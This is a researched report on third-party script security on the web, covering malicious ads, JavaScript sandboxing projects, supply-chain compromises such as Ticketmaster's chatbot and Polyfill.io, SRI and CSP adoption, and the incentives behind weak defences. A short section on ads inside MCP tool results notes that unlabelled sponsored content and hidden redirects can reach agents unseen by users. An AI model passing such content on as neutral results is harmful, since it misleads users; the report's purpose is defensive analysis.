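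The measurements support part of this argument, since about 99% of the ads that Zarras and colleagues collected showed no sign of being malicious. Google's figures are harder to interpret. If it stopped just over 99% of 8.3 billion bad ads before anyone saw them, people may still have seen up to 83 million before it removed them. The 99% also covers only the ads that Google eventually caught, so it might exclude well-cloaked ones. Most of the 8.3 billion probably had nothing to do with malware, because the total includes violations of rules on trademarks, gambling and much else.

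Counts of suspended accounts are also hard to interpret. PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, reports that Google suspended 12.7 million accounts in 2023 and 39.2 million in 2024, before the drop to 24.9 million. Google attributes the drop to greater precision and says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80%. That may be right, but it's impossible to tell from the number of suspensions alone whether fewer dishonest advertisers got through.

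Zarras and colleagues proposed two changes involving the whole advertising chain. Networks could share a blacklist, so that an advertiser rejected by one could not try the next. They could also temporarily exclude any network that delivered malicious ads from the resale auctions, which would give it a financial reason to improve its filters. The researchers thought an ad blocker was the safest protection for readers, but they warned that websites that depend on advertising would suffer if everyone used one.

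### Ads in agents' tool results

Advertising has begun to appear in agent tools, though still rarely. In November 2026, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 open MCP servers, or 0.57% (*Ads for Agents*). When they called tools that only read data, 226 servers returned ads in the results.

So far there is little sign of the web's long resale chains. The researchers identified 173 ad networks that target agents, but traced 54% of the ads to the server's own operator and only 4% to an outside service or other third-party content. They could not trace the remaining 42%, so the share from outside networks may be higher. Most of the operators' ads were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission when someone buys.

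An agent's user may never see that a result is an ad, because the model decides what to pass on. Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the operator's own server. The researchers did not open the links and don't report that any were malicious, but an operator could later change where such a redirect leads.

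Ad blockers' lists do little against these ads. EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5% of the ad links, because blocking an operator's server would also block the tool's ordinary content. Pouryousef and colleagues propose that MCP results label each ad in a separate field that gives the advertiser and the link's real destination, so that the host can show these details to the user regardless of what the model writes. The operator would fill in that field, but hosts and marketplaces could check it against the links in the same result.

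## Attempts to confine outside scripts, 2007 to 2025

From 2007, social networks, browser makers and researchers tried to let sites use outside code without giving it the page's full authority. A sandbox limits what a script can do once it is running. Two other defences mainly control which scripts can load. Content Security Policy (CSP) lets a site tell the browser which sources it may load content from, and Subresource Integrity (SRI) makes the browser reject a file that has changed.

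### Frames and the sandbox attribute

The simplest method is to put the outside code in a frame, as websites do with most ads. If an online shop shows a map of its branches in a frame loaded from the map company's server, the same-origin policy keeps the map's scripts away from the shop's forms and cookies. The map also can't draw outside its frame. The two pages can share data, such as the customer's postcode, by sending each other messages, and the code on each page determines which messages it accepts.

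West's *Play safely in sandboxed IFrames* points out that outside code in a frame can still open pop-ups, start videos and run browser plugins. It can also redirect the whole window, as malicious ads sometimes do.

The sandbox attribute, a setting in the frame's markup, removes these abilities. Used alone, it blocks scripts, forms, pop-ups, plugins and redirection of the window. It also gives the content a unique origin, so the content can't read even the cookies of the site it came from. The site's owner can restore most abilities one at a time with keywords. West uses Twitter's "Tweet" button as an example. The button needed scripts to respond to a click. It also needed a pop-up and a form for the tweet, and its real origin to read Twitter's cookies and tell who was logged in. Plugins and redirection stayed blocked.

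Two of the keywords, "allow-scripts" and "allow-same-origin", together cancel the sandbox if the framed page has the same origin as the page around it. The first lets the framed page run scripts, and the second lets it keep its real origin. A script in the frame can then delete the sandbox attribute from the surrounding page and reload the frame without restrictions. W3C's *The iframe element* (2011), a draft from the web's main standards body, already included this warning. A shop that copies a third-party widget to its own server and frames it with both keywords therefore has no real protection from it.

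If the widget comes from another origin, the same-origin policy prevents it from changing the attribute, so the sandbox keeps working. *The iframe element*, part of WHATWG's current HTML standard, gives the example of a map gadget from another site. Even with both keywords, the sandbox blocks the gadget's plugins and pop-ups. WHATWG recommends serving files that may be hostile from a separate domain, even if they are sandboxed, because an attacker could persuade someone to open a file directly, outside the frame.

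Sites could not rely on the iframe `sandbox` attribute at first. WebDX's *Sandboxed iframes* dates support to 2010 in Chrome and Safari, 2012 in Firefox and 2015 in Edge.

Advertisers often wanted ads that could do more than fill a fixed rectangle. In 2013 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, published a standard called SafeFrame, which puts the ad in a frame from another origin and defines a set of messages between the ad and the page. An ad can request, for example, permission to expand over the article or a measure of how much of the ad is visible, and the publisher's code can refuse. SafeFrame came into use on ordinary websites, partly because Google's ad server supports it. But an ad in a SafeFrame can still redirect the window unless the sandbox attribute or the browser prevents it.

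### Rewriting JavaScript into a safer language

Some platforms wanted outside code to run directly in their own pages, so they couldn't isolate it in a frame. They needed to know beforehand that a script was harmless, which is hard in JavaScript. Its eval function, for instance, runs any text as code, and a checker can't know what that text will be if the script fetches it later. Several projects therefore banned such features and accepted only scripts written in the rest of the language. *JavaScript Sandboxing* (Van Acker and Sabelfeld, 2016) surveys these projects.

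ADsafe, by Douglas Crockford, was a subset of JavaScript for advertisements. It banned eval and global variables, and gave each ad an object through which it could make approved changes to the page. A separate program rejected any script that broke the rules. ADsafe forbade the expression a[i], which looks up an item in a collection, because i might contain the name of a dangerous property, but it allowed a[+i] because the plus sign always produces a number. Researchers still found several ways out of ADsafe, including one that reached the surrounding page's global variables.

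Facebook faced the problem on a larger scale when it opened its site to outside applications in May 2007. It hosted the applications' front ends, so without changes their scripts would have run in Facebook's own origin and could have taken over users' accounts. Facebook's servers therefore rewrote the scripts into a subset of JavaScript called FBJS. The rewriter added a prefix to each application's top-level names, which kept the application from accessing the page's own objects, and wrapped risky expressions in checks that ran in the browser.

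Researchers escaped from FBJS twice. They first used JavaScript's error handling to replace Facebook's checks with their own. After Facebook fixed that, they got past a check with a value that changed between being checked and being used.

By July 2008, about 33,000 applications used the wider system that included FBJS, but some developers complained that it was buggy and forced them to abandon normal web practice. Facebook announced in August 2010 that it would move applications into frames, and it removed the old system in 2012.

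Google's Caja had a more general design. Its rewriter ensured that a script started with no access to the page's objects. The site then gave the script selected objects that exposed only approved functions. A calendar widget, for example, might receive an object that could change only the widget's box on the page. Google used Caja in several products, including Google Sites. Yahoo and MySpace used it for outside applications, but both later dropped it. Van Acker and Sabelfeld could not establish why, but they report a common opinion that developers expected to use full JavaScript.

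They also thought Caja would probably not go away soon. Its developers' experience had helped shape JavaScript's "strict mode", a standard subset that is easier to secure. But Google archived the project on 31 January 2021 and stopped fixing its security flaws. Google said that Caja had not kept up with security research, and that both Google engineers and outsiders had reported vulnerabilities.

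Jupyter Notebook, a program for interactive computing, still used an outdated version of Caja to clean untrusted files, according to Launchpad's vulnerability record *CVE 2021-32798*. A malicious notebook could use a publicly known way around Caja to run code on the computer of anyone who opened it.

Google had advised people who used Caja for cleaning up HTML to switch to its Closure toolkit. It then scheduled part of that toolkit for retirement in August 2024 (Google, *Closure Library*). A site that adopted another company's sandbox took on one more outside dependency, which the supplier could also stop maintaining.

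### Supervising a script while it runs

A browser can check each sensitive action as a script attempts it, instead of checking the script beforehand. ConScript, a research system from 2010, did this in a modified version of Internet Explorer 8. The site's owner wrote a small policy function and attached it to one of the browser's functions. Whenever a script called the browser's function, the policy ran first and could block the call. One sample policy blocked scripts from reading or setting cookies. ConScript stored the policy inside the browser's JavaScript engine, where the page's scripts could not remove it. It had a negligible effect on the speed of whole pages.

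ConScript's policies could be very precise, but the site's owner had to write them. The later WebJail paper argued that such an expressive policy language would confuse people and slow adoption. WebJail instead sorted the browser's sensitive functions into nine categories, such as storage and outside communication. For each category, the owner allowed everything, blocked everything, or listed what to allow.

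AdJail worked in ordinary browsers. It ran an advertisement in a hidden frame with a different origin from the page, and copied into that frame only the parts of the page that the publisher had marked as readable. When the ad changed something in the hidden frame, AdJail repeated the change on the real page if the publisher's policy allowed it. It also passed the reader's clicks back to the ad. It had to avoid downloading the ad's content twice, because the ad network would have counted two views. The average page load time rose by a third, from 489 to 652 milliseconds.

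These systems apparently saw little use outside research. ConScript and WebJail could protect only visitors with a modified browser, and someone would have had to update that browser with every new release. Browser makers could have solved this by adopting one of the designs, but Van Acker and Sabelfeld note that none had won general acceptance. Systems that worked in ordinary browsers could be very slow. TreeHouse, which moved scripts into background processes, slowed its test applications by a factor of 15 to 176.

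### What 100 popular scripts needed

A sandbox for outside scripts needs a list of what each script may do. Nikiforakis and colleagues tested whether a simple yes or no for each ability would be enough. They visited pages that used the 100 scripts most often included by popular sites. A program between the browser and the internet added code to each page that recorded which scripts took part in each call to a sensitive function.

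| Action | Scripts, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Read cookies | 41 |
| Write to the page with document.write | 36 |
| Set cookies | 30 |
| Run text as code with eval | 28 |
| Send background requests | 14 |
| Use the browser's local storage | 3 |
| Ask for the visitor's location | 0 |

These numbers are minimums, because a script may contain code that did not run during the visit.

Confining outside scripts was difficult because honest scripts used the same functions an attacker would want. A visitor counter reads and sets cookies to recognise returning visitors. If an intruder replaces it with a script that steals customers' login cookies, that script also needs to read cookies. A sandbox that only decides whether a script may read cookies has to allow both or block both. Nikiforakis and colleagues concluded that most cases would require more detailed permissions. An agent's mail tool presents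 the same difficulty, since it needs access to the messages a malicious version would steal.

Simple permissions are still useful for blocking abilities that a script doesn't need. None of the 100 scripts requested the visitor's location, so a site could have blocked access to it with no apparent loss of function. In the test, 59 scripts also did not read cookies, although some may do so at other times. Simple permissions are weaker protection when a script needs its most dangerous abilities to work, as it often does.

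A detailed profile could let the visitor counter read its own cookie but not the login cookie, or allow eval only for unpacking data. Somebody would have to write such a profile for every script. Software can record what a script does during a trial run, but it misses code that doesn't run then and can't easily determine why the script needed each thing it used. Software that only reads the code can't account for whatever the script loads later.

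The profile also has to be revised whenever a legitimate update changes what the script does, or the sandbox will break the new version. Nikiforakis and colleagues monitored several hundred widely used scripts for a week, leaving out those that changed on every download, and found that 10.21% changed at least once. At that rate, a site with five such scripts would have about a 42% chance of at least one change in a given week, assuming the scripts changed independently. Somebody would have had to check each update, although many would not have affected a profile.

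### Why sites kept loading scripts directly

Many scripts do work that is impossible from inside a frame. A library such as jQuery would be useless there because its purpose is to find and change elements of the surrounding page. An analytics script in a frame of another origin could count visits, but it couldn't detect which products a visitor clicked on unless the shop wrote code to send it that information. More than a third of the popular scripts used document.write, which adds content to the page itself.

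Safe subsets of JavaScript relied on each script's author to adapt the script. Van Acker and Sabelfeld point out that jQuery's developers would have needed separate versions for ADsafe, FBJS and Caja, and had little incentive to write them. A site could instead rewrite ordinary scripts on its own server, but this broke scripts that the supplier personalised for each visitor. The browser would request the script from the site, so it would not send the cookies that the supplier used to identify the visitor.

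A direct script tag had none of these problems and needed no manual updates. Van Acker and Sabelfeld suggest that developers may also have seen no clear need for a sandbox, doubted that sandboxes were secure, or found them too hard to deploy.

### The sandbox attribute in 2025

Plain frames and the sandbox attribute have lasted best of these methods because every major browser supports them. *Security*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, reports that use of the sandbox attribute rose from 20.0% in 2024 to 22.7% in 2025. In the 2024 edition, this is a percentage of frames, not websites, and the 2025 figure appears to use the same base. Neither figure includes scripts that sites load directly.

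The rise mostly reverses an earlier fall. In 2022, the attribute was on 22.1% of frames on desktop pages and 21.2% on mobile pages. HTTP Archive suggests that one embedded service could have caused the fall by leaving the attribute out of the code it gives to customers. If so, that service's code affected the figure more than any decision by site owners did.

Most site owners who use the sandbox attribute restore the two most important abilities it removes, running scripts and keeping the content's origin. Among sandboxed frames on mobile pages in 2025, 98.5% allowed the first and 97.8% allowed the second. At least 96.3% therefore allowed both, so fewer than 1% of all frames had a sandbox that withheld either one. Under the HTML standard, the second permission only lets the content keep the origin it already had, although HTTP Archive describes it as making the content part of the surrounding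 page's origin. The two permissions together therefore undo the sandbox only when the framed page comes from the site's own origin, and the published figures don't show how often that happens.

The sandbox attribute still blocks some abuse by content from other sites. In 2024, only about a quarter of sandboxed frames had unrestricted permission to redirect the window. Most of the others could not send a reader to a fake virus scanner unless the reader clicked first.

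## Compromised script hosts and integrity checks, 2011 to 2026

A sandbox can't detect whether a script has changed since the site's owner chose it. Attackers can break into the supplier's server and change the file, or the supplier can sell its domain to someone who changes it.

### qTip2, December 2011

On 8 December 2011, attackers exploited a flaw in WordPress, a publishing program, to break into the website that distributed qTip2, a popular add-on for the jQuery library. They altered qTip2, and according to Nikiforakis and colleagues, the site distributed the malicious version for 33 days.

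Hosting a local copy of a script protects a site from later changes to the original, so it helps only if the copied version was clean. A site that copied qTip2 to its own server before 8 December would have been safe, but one that copied it during the next 33 days would have kept the malicious version even after the supplier cleaned up.

### The Ticketmaster chatbot, 2018

In February 2018, card thieves added code to a chatbot script that Ticketmaster's pages loaded from the servers of its supplier, Inbenta. Ticketmaster had also put the chatbot on its payment page, so the added code could collect names, card numbers, expiry dates and security codes as customers typed them. On some pages, the chatbot ran even if the customer never used it.

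The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the theft, and its *Penalty Notice* (2020) describes how long Ticketmaster took to find the cause. On 6 April, about 50 customers of the bank Monzo reported fraud. One customer had mistyped a card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, so the payment failed, and somebody later tried to use the card with the same wrong date. Monzo called this "smoking gun" proof. By Monzo's account, Ticketmaster replied on 19 April that it had found no evidence of a breach.

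In early May, a Twitter user warned that Inbenta was serving two versions of a file and that one contained an "infected line". Ticketmaster replied that this was "not a virus" but its help widget. The user then explained that the extra line sent information to an outside website. In June, Ticketmaster's investigators scanned 117 terabytes of data and found no malware, perhaps because the chatbot's script went straight from Inbenta to customers' browsers without passing through Ticketmaster's systems. Ticketmaster took about nine weeks from Monzo's warning to run a payment through its own page and watch where the data went. It disabled the chatbot on most of its sites on 23 June, the day after Barclaycard reported about 37,000 cases of known fraud.

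Ticketmaster notified 9.4 million customers that the breach might have affected them. Barclays found that around 60,000 cards had been compromised, and Monzo replaced about 6,000. In November 2020, the ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million. The fine covered only the last month of the breach, because the data protection law the ICO applied took effect on 25 May 2018. Ticketmaster said it would appeal, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Ticketmaster is fined £1.25m for data breach*.

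Ticketmaster argued that it could not have foreseen such a novel attack and was entitled to rely on a reputable supplier whose contract required malware-free software. The ICO rejected both arguments. It listed 12 publications from 2014 to 2018 that discussed the risks of outside scripts or suppliers. The earliest, a blog post about a bank's website, warned that an attacker could send the original script to the bank's own staff and a malicious one to chosen customers.

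The ICO also did not accept that a contract gave protection comparable to a technical check. Ticketmaster completed a security review of Inbenta in 2013 and did not complete another until 2018, when the breach was already under way. Inbenta held a recognised security certificate, but the ICO gave it little weight because the standard behind it does not apply directly to software development.

Inbenta's chief executive said the company would have advised against using the script on a payment page. The ICO thought Inbenta probably knew about this use, but still held Ticketmaster responsible for its own page. Customers did not need a chatbot to pay, so Ticketmaster could easily have prevented the breach by leaving it off the payment page. After the breach, Ticketmaster removed every third-party script except Google Analytics from the page.

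British Airways suffered a similar theft that summer, but no third-party script was involved. The ICO (2020) found that an attacker used compromised login details to enter the airline's network, then edited a JavaScript file on the airline's own website to send customers' card data to a lookalike domain. The attacker may have accessed the data of about 429,612 customers and staff, according to WiredGov's *ICO fines British Airways £20m for data breach*. Hosting every script locally therefore removes the risk from suppliers, but an attacker who breaks into the site can still alter its scripts.

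### Polyfill.io, 2024

A polyfill is code that adds a missing feature to an old browser. The Financial Times developed Polyfill.io, a free service that supplied polyfills through a single script tag. The service identified each visitor's browser and returned only the polyfills that browser needed (Willison, 2024, *25th June 2024*).

In February 2024, a little-known company called Funnull bought the domain. Andrew Betts, the service's original developer, told website owners to remove the script at once. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2024) shared his concern and hosted a copy of the code for sites that wanted to switch. Developers therefore had about four months' warning, but nothing changed on the sites using the script, so an owner who missed the news had no reason to check.

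By 8 June, Cloudflare's monitoring had recorded malicious files connected with Polyfill.io. Sansec's *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (2024) made the attack public on 25 June. Polyfill.io's script had been loading a second script from a domain whose name imitated Google Analytics, which sent some mobile visitors to a sports betting site. Like the cloaked ads that fooled ad networks' reviewers, the code avoided the people most likely to investigate. It ran only on certain devices at certain hours, did nothing if it detected a site administrator, and waited if the page used an analytics service, presumably to stay out of the statistics.

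Nobody has published a version that stole passwords or card numbers. But the service generated each response separately, so a version aimed at a few chosen visitors might never have reached a researcher. cside's *Web Supply Chain Attack Explained* (2026) concludes that nobody can now determine whether such a version existed. cside sells script monitoring, so it has an interest in emphasising such dangers, but its conclusion follows from how the service worked.

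A year earlier, in June 2023, a user of a Chinese developers' forum had warned of a very similar attack, in which a code library on another script host, bootcss.com, was redirecting mobile visitors. *July 2* (2024), a report by the internet-scanning company Censys, links bootcss.com to the same Cloudflare account as Polyfill.io.

### The response to Polyfill.io

Millions of websites send their traffic through Cloudflare, which can change pages on their way to the visitor. On 26 June 2024, the company announced that it would replace Polyfill.io addresses in script tags with the address of its own copy. It switched this on automatically for sites on its free plan, whose owners often lack the resources to react quickly. Customers on paid plans could switch it on with one click. Cloudflare did not block Polyfill.io outright because it feared that many sites would stop working.

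The replacement skipped any page that had a CSP. Such a page might allow scripts from Polyfill.io but not from Cloudflare's address, in which case the browser would have blocked the replacement. Some of the more careful site owners therefore had to fix the problem by hand.

On 27 June, Funnull's domain registrar, Namecheap, suspended the domain. This stopped the attack on every site at once, including sites that didn't use Cloudflare. Both remedies depended on a large intermediary and required nothing from most site owners.

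On 29 May 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull and Liu Lizhi, one of its administrators, mainly because the company had supplied internet addresses and web designs to investment scams. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million. The Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Takes Action Against Major Cyber Scam Facilitator*, also says that in 2024 Funnull bought a repository of code used by web developers and altered it to redirect visitors to scam and gambling sites. It doesn't name Polyfill, but the description fits. The sanctions froze Funnull's property in the United States and generally prohibit Americans from doing business with it.

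### Why the counts of affected sites differ

Sansec reported that more than 100,000 sites used Polyfill.io's script, Censys counted 384,773 hosts, and cside gives a figure of more than 490,000 websites.

cside says that the lowest figure came from the limits of a search tool. Researchers had used PublicWWW, which searches the source code of web pages and by default stops at 100,000 results. When cside searched past the limit, it found more than 490,000 websites. Sansec's report doesn't explain its method, but it claimed only "100K+", so the two figures don't contradict each other.

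Censys counted servers rather than websites. It included any server on the public internet whose responses contained the script's address or a close variant of it. One server can hold many small websites, and one large website can use many servers. About 62% of the servers were in the network of a single German hosting company, Hetzner. Censys took its count on 2 July, a week after Sansec's report, when some owners had already removed the script. cside treats the Censys count as confirmation of its own number. The count supports a total in the hundreds of thousands, but it can't confirm a particular number of websites.

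Of the three figures, cside's is the best measure of how many websites contained the script. All three measure exposure rather than how many visitors the script redirected. They also leave out sites that loaded Polyfill.io only through another supplier's script, because the Polyfill.io address would not appear in those sites' own pages.

In May 2026, almost two years after the suspension, PublicWWW still listed 61,593 pages that contained the address. If the domain became active again, its owner could run code on those pages.

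### How SRI and CSP work

SRI relies on a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is practically impossible. Suppose that an online shop uses a calendar library from a CDN. The developer inspects version 3.1, calculates its hash and puts it into the script tag:

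```
<script src="https://cdn.example/calendar-3.1.js"
  integrity="sha256-[hash of the approved file]"
  crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
```

When a customer opens the page, the browser downloads the file, calculates its hash and compares it with the developer's hash. If they differ, the browser refuses to run the file. This is a form of pinning, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version so that it can't change unnoticed. A matching hash shows only that the file is the same one the developer approved. If the developer calculated the hash from a copy that was already malicious, the browser will run that copy. The check also doesn't cover other scripts that the library loads.

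A CSP is a list of rules that the site sends along with the page. The shop might send this one:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://stats.example;
  connect-src 'self' https://stats.example
```

The first rule lets the page load scripts only from the shop's own server and its statistics company. The second limits where scripts can send data through background requests. Other rules can cover images, forms and frames, which scripts can also use to send data out.

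If the shop's developer mistypes a supplier's address in a script tag, the browser won't load a script from the mistyped domain unless the CSP contains the same mistake. But Nikiforakis and colleagues point out that a CSP doesn't block scripts from an approved host that attackers have taken over. Newer versions of CSP also accept hashes, and a policy that uses them has the same strengths and limits as SRI.

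The two features would have worked differently in each of the cases above:

| Case | SRI | CSP with a list of approved sources |
|---|---|---|
| qTip2 | Would have blocked the altered file if the hash came from a clean copy, but browsers did not yet support SRI | Would have let the file load from its approved host |
| Ticketmaster | Would have blocked the altered script in browsers that supported SRI | Would have let the script load, but could have stopped it from sending card data to an unlisted server |
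| British Airways | Would have failed if the attacker could also change the hash in the page | Could have stopped the data from leaving, unless the attacker also changed the policy |
| Polyfill.io | Would have blocked the malicious code, but also legitimate versions with a different hash | Would have let the main script load, but could have blocked the second script from the fake analytics domain |

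A CSP could have helped against the Polyfill.io attack only because the attackers put the redirect in a second script. If they had put it in the main script, a list of approved script sources would have made no difference.

SRI was also a poor fit for Polyfill.io's normal service. Current and ten-year-old browsers needed different polyfills, so the service sent them different files from the same address, and no single hash could match them all. A script tag can contain several hashes, but the site owner would have had to list one for every version the service might return and update the list whenever the service changed its code.

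Ticketmaster similarly told the ICO that SRI was unworkable for changing scripts, because it would need a new hash every time Inbenta edited the chatbot. The ICO replied that Ticketmaster didn't know how often Inbenta made changes, so it couldn't know how much work this would be. According to Ticketmaster's own information, SRI would have protected more than half of its customers. The ICO would also have accepted a good reason for not using SRI and evidence that Ticketmaster had considered alternatives such as a CSP, a frame or a local copy. Inbenta now recommends a local copy.

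The ICO had the stronger case about this page, where the script was optional and the data was valuable. But Ticketmaster had a point about SRI in general, since a hash protects a page only as long as someone keeps the hash up to date.

### How often a hash would break

In the study by Nikiforakis and colleagues, 10.21% of popular scripts changed within a week, and any SRI hashes for them would have needed replacing each time. The researchers took the 1,000 scripts included most often in their crawl, of which they could still download 803 four months later. They fetched each of these three times within an hour. About 4% were different every time, probably because the supplier inserted something like the date or a random number, so a fixed hash could never have worked for them.

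The 10.21% refers to the remaining scripts. Most of those that changed did so only once, but 1.36% of the scripts changed at least three times.

Now imagine a page with 20 of the scripts that they followed. Each has an 89.79% chance of staying the same for a week. If they change independently, the chance that at least one hash breaks in a given week is:

1 − 0.8979^20 ≈ 88%

The scripts probably don't change quite independently, because one supplier may update several on the same day. That would lower the share of weeks in which any hash breaks, but more hashes would break at once in those weeks. But the calculation also leaves out the scripts that changed on every download. If the owner picked 20 scripts at random from all 803, the chance of including at least one of those would be about 56%.

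The problem may have worsened since then. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (So, Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) cites a crawl of tens of thousands of domains in which only 3% of scripts had static content. The 2012 test covered only the most popular scripts, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the crawl suggests that basic SRI suits a small minority of scripts.

When a script no longer matches its hash, the visitor's browser blocks it, and the feature it provided disappears. The site's owner may not find out, because browsers report the failure only in their developer console, as So and colleagues point out. An owner who has lost a payment button this way might reasonably prefer to remove the hash.

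Hashes also conflict with the automatic library updates that some CDNs offer. Swierzy, Ohm and Meier (2025), in *Insecure Ingredients?*, note that developers have to choose between these updates and SRI. A hash protects a page from a malicious new version, but the page keeps a flawed old one until somebody changes the tag.

Local copies may now be the better choice for many libraries. Modern sites often combine their libraries into a single file, or bundle, that they usually host themselves. Swierzy and colleagues studied the 100,000 most popular domains and found that owners updated bundled libraries significantly faster than libraries loaded from CDNs, and that the bundles contained up to ten times fewer library versions with known flaws. In 2017, Lauinger and colleagues had found self-hosted copies of jQuery slightly more likely to be vulnerable than copies from elsewhere, so modern build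 tools may have made updates easier. But Swierzy and colleagues also saw signs that a few widespread vendors were responsible for many of the prompt updates, so ordinary site owners may not have become much more careful.

### How many sites use SRI and CSP

HTTP Archive found SRI on 25.9% of desktop pages and 23.6% of mobile pages in 2025, about 2.5 percentage points more than a year earlier. A page can count towards these figures even if only one of its scripts has a hash, so they don't measure how many scripts SRI protects.

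Much of this use probably comes from the suppliers. A single Google host provided about 35% of the scripts with hashes on desktop pages, and most of the other common hosts were CDNs. The security researcher Helme notes that all the major CDNs have for years offered script tags that already contain the hash. A developer who copies such a tag gets SRI without having to think about it. A hash in the site's own page gives real protection, but a hash that the supplier's script adds when it loads a second file gives less, because an attacker who controls the first script can leave the hash out.

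CSP has spread from almost nothing. In June 2026, Helme (2026) requested the home pages of the top million sites. Of the 819,002 that responded, 170,057 (20.8%) sent a CSP, up from 1,365 in his August 2015 crawl. HTTP Archive, which crawls a much larger set of sites, reports a similar share of 21.9% for 2025. Helme's figure may miss some of the most valuable uses. Many customers of his CSP monitoring service send a policy only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments, which his crawler doesn't visit.

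Many of these policies are weak. A common setting called "unsafe-inline" allows any script written directly into the page, which undermines CSP's original purpose of stopping attackers from injecting code through flaws such as a badly filtered comment box. Helme found the setting in 46.8% of policies, while HTTP Archive reports 92%.

The figures differ so much because HTTP Archive counted only policies that contain a rule about scripts, whereas Helme counted all policies, many of which have none. The most common uses of CSP are to make the browser use encrypted connections and to stop other sites from putting the page in a frame. A policy that does only these things doesn't need "unsafe-inline", but it also places no limit on third-party scripts. If both percentages applied to the same set of sites, at most about half of all policies would contain a script rule. That would be roughly one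 in ten of the sites that answered Helme's crawler.

For a site with a compromised supplier, the missing script rules are a bigger problem than "unsafe-inline". "Unsafe-inline" doesn't let the page load files from unlisted hosts, and removing it would not have blocked the altered chatbot or polyfills, because both came from addresses the sites had chosen to include.

### Newer checks

The owner of a site with thousands of pages may not know which scripts lack a hash. A newer browser feature, the Integrity-Policy header, helps to find them. The site sends the header with each page, and the visitor's browser reports every script that loads without SRI. Helme advises owners to begin in this report-only mode and add the missing hashes. They can later make the browser block any script without one. The header makes it easier to use SRI consistently, but it doesn't help with scripts that change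 too often to have a hash.

To protect those scripts, So and colleagues built a system called LiMS. The site's owner writes rules about what should stay true of a script, instead of requiring an identical file. A rule might reject scripts from recently registered domains, or raise an alarm if a script contacts a company for the first time.

The system installs a service worker, a small program that can intercept every request the page makes, in the visitor's browser. The service worker queries the site's server to check whether a request is allowed. The server responds using the results of its latest checks, and the browser stores the response for a while. If a script has broken a rule, the system blocks it for all visitors and notifies the owner.

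The researchers simulated LiMS on 450 sites. It added 250 to 400 milliseconds to the typical first visit, depending on the connection, and almost nothing to later visits. To see how often owners would have to adjust the rule about new domains, the researchers examined a year of archived home pages from 85 sites. On 45 of them, the owners never added a link to a domain newer than the ones they already used, so the rule would have needed little attention.

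The rule about new domains would have caught attackers who registered an abandoned domain, but not the sale of Polyfill.io, because that domain was about ten years old. The rule about new contacts looks more useful here, since the altered chatbot and polyfills both contacted servers that the originals had not.

The server might still have missed the change in Polyfill.io's script. LiMS checks scripts from the site's own server because a service worker can't read the contents of files from other origins. Polyfill.io sent its malicious code only to certain mobile visitors, so a check from a data centre could have received a clean file. To catch such differences, So and colleagues suggest that owners add a separate test that imitates different devices and networks. LiMS can also check the second script's address when a visitor's browser requests it. Even if the server had never received the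 malicious version of the first script, LiMS could have blocked the fake analytics domain under the rule about new domains, if that domain was new enough.

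## Why insecure inclusion lasted, and what it predicts for agent tools

Site owners have had the sandbox attribute, CSP and SRI for about a decade, but most use them only partly or not at all. Some reasons are technical, such as scripts that change too often to be pinned to a hash. Others are economic, and these are more likely to apply to agents because they don't depend on how browsers work. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical failings do.

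### Who gains and who pays

Anderson compared how banks handled disputes over cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to prove that a complaining customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. Anderson concluded that systems in general are prone to trouble when the party who could protect them is not the one who suffers when they fail.

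A comparison of four countries can't rule out other causes, but the rule fits websites well. Theobald (2021), in *How Third-Party services often clash with website security mechanisms*, points out that advertising is often the best way for a site to earn money from its content. An owner who removes the ads loses that income immediately, while the harm from a malicious ad falls mostly on readers.

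Suppose a chat widget saves a shop £5,000 a year and has a 0.1% yearly chance of being compromised. A compromise would cost the shop £500,000 and its customers and their banks a combined £10 million. The shop's expected loss is £500 a year, so it keeps the widget. The expected loss to everyone, including the shop, is £10,500 a year, more than twice what the widget saves. In this invented example, the shop would drop the widget only if its own loss from a compromise exceeded £5 million.

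Incentives don't fully explain why insecure inclusion lasted. Banks have a lot to lose, yet financial sites were among the worst for vulnerable libraries in the crawl by Lauinger and colleagues.

### Suppliers who want a free hand

The supplier of a script can fix a bug or add a feature for all its customers at once, without asking any of them. Strict security settings on a customer's site interfere with these updates. Steffens, Musch and colleagues, in *Who's Hosting the Block Party?* (2021), measured how often suppliers' code made such settings impractical. They crawled 10,000 popular sites weekly for 12 weeks and analysed the 8,041 where they found scripts. They assumed that each owner had already fixed the site's own code, and tested whether outside code would still conflict with the settings.

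On 75% of the sites studied, some third-party code would have broken unless the site's Content Security Policy (CSP) contained "unsafe-inline". More than half of the sites could not rely fully on Subresource Integrity (SRI), because some third-party scripts changed at random from one request to the next. Suppliers such as Facebook and the ad exchange DoubleClick often varied only tiny parts of a script, so they might have been able to keep the file constant and put the variable part elsewhere. But they would have been doing that work mostly for other people's benefit.

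A supplier can also sell its service. A free service brings its owner hosting bills and little income, so an honest buyer has little reason to pay much for it. A criminal who wants to run code on hundreds of thousands of sites has good reason to pay more. The highest bidder for an abandoned free service may therefore be the buyer most likely to misuse it, and the sale of Polyfill.io to Funnull fits that pattern.

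### Copied code

Many developers add a third-party script by copying a few lines from the supplier's website, so the supplier's example largely determines how secure the result is. *An Empirical Study of the Use of Integrity Verification Mechanisms* (Chapuis, Omolola and colleagues, 2020) tracked the spread of SRI using crawls of about 3 billion web addresses. Use of SRI rose from less than 1% of pages in October 2017 to 3.40% in September 2019, mainly through libraries whose websites offered ready-made tags containing a hash.

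Among the 15 most widely used outside resources, Chapuis and colleagues found four with a hash in the supplier's example, and all four were libraries. The examples for five add-ons from Google and Twitter had no hash. One of those add-ons, Google's advertising code, was the most widely used resource of all.

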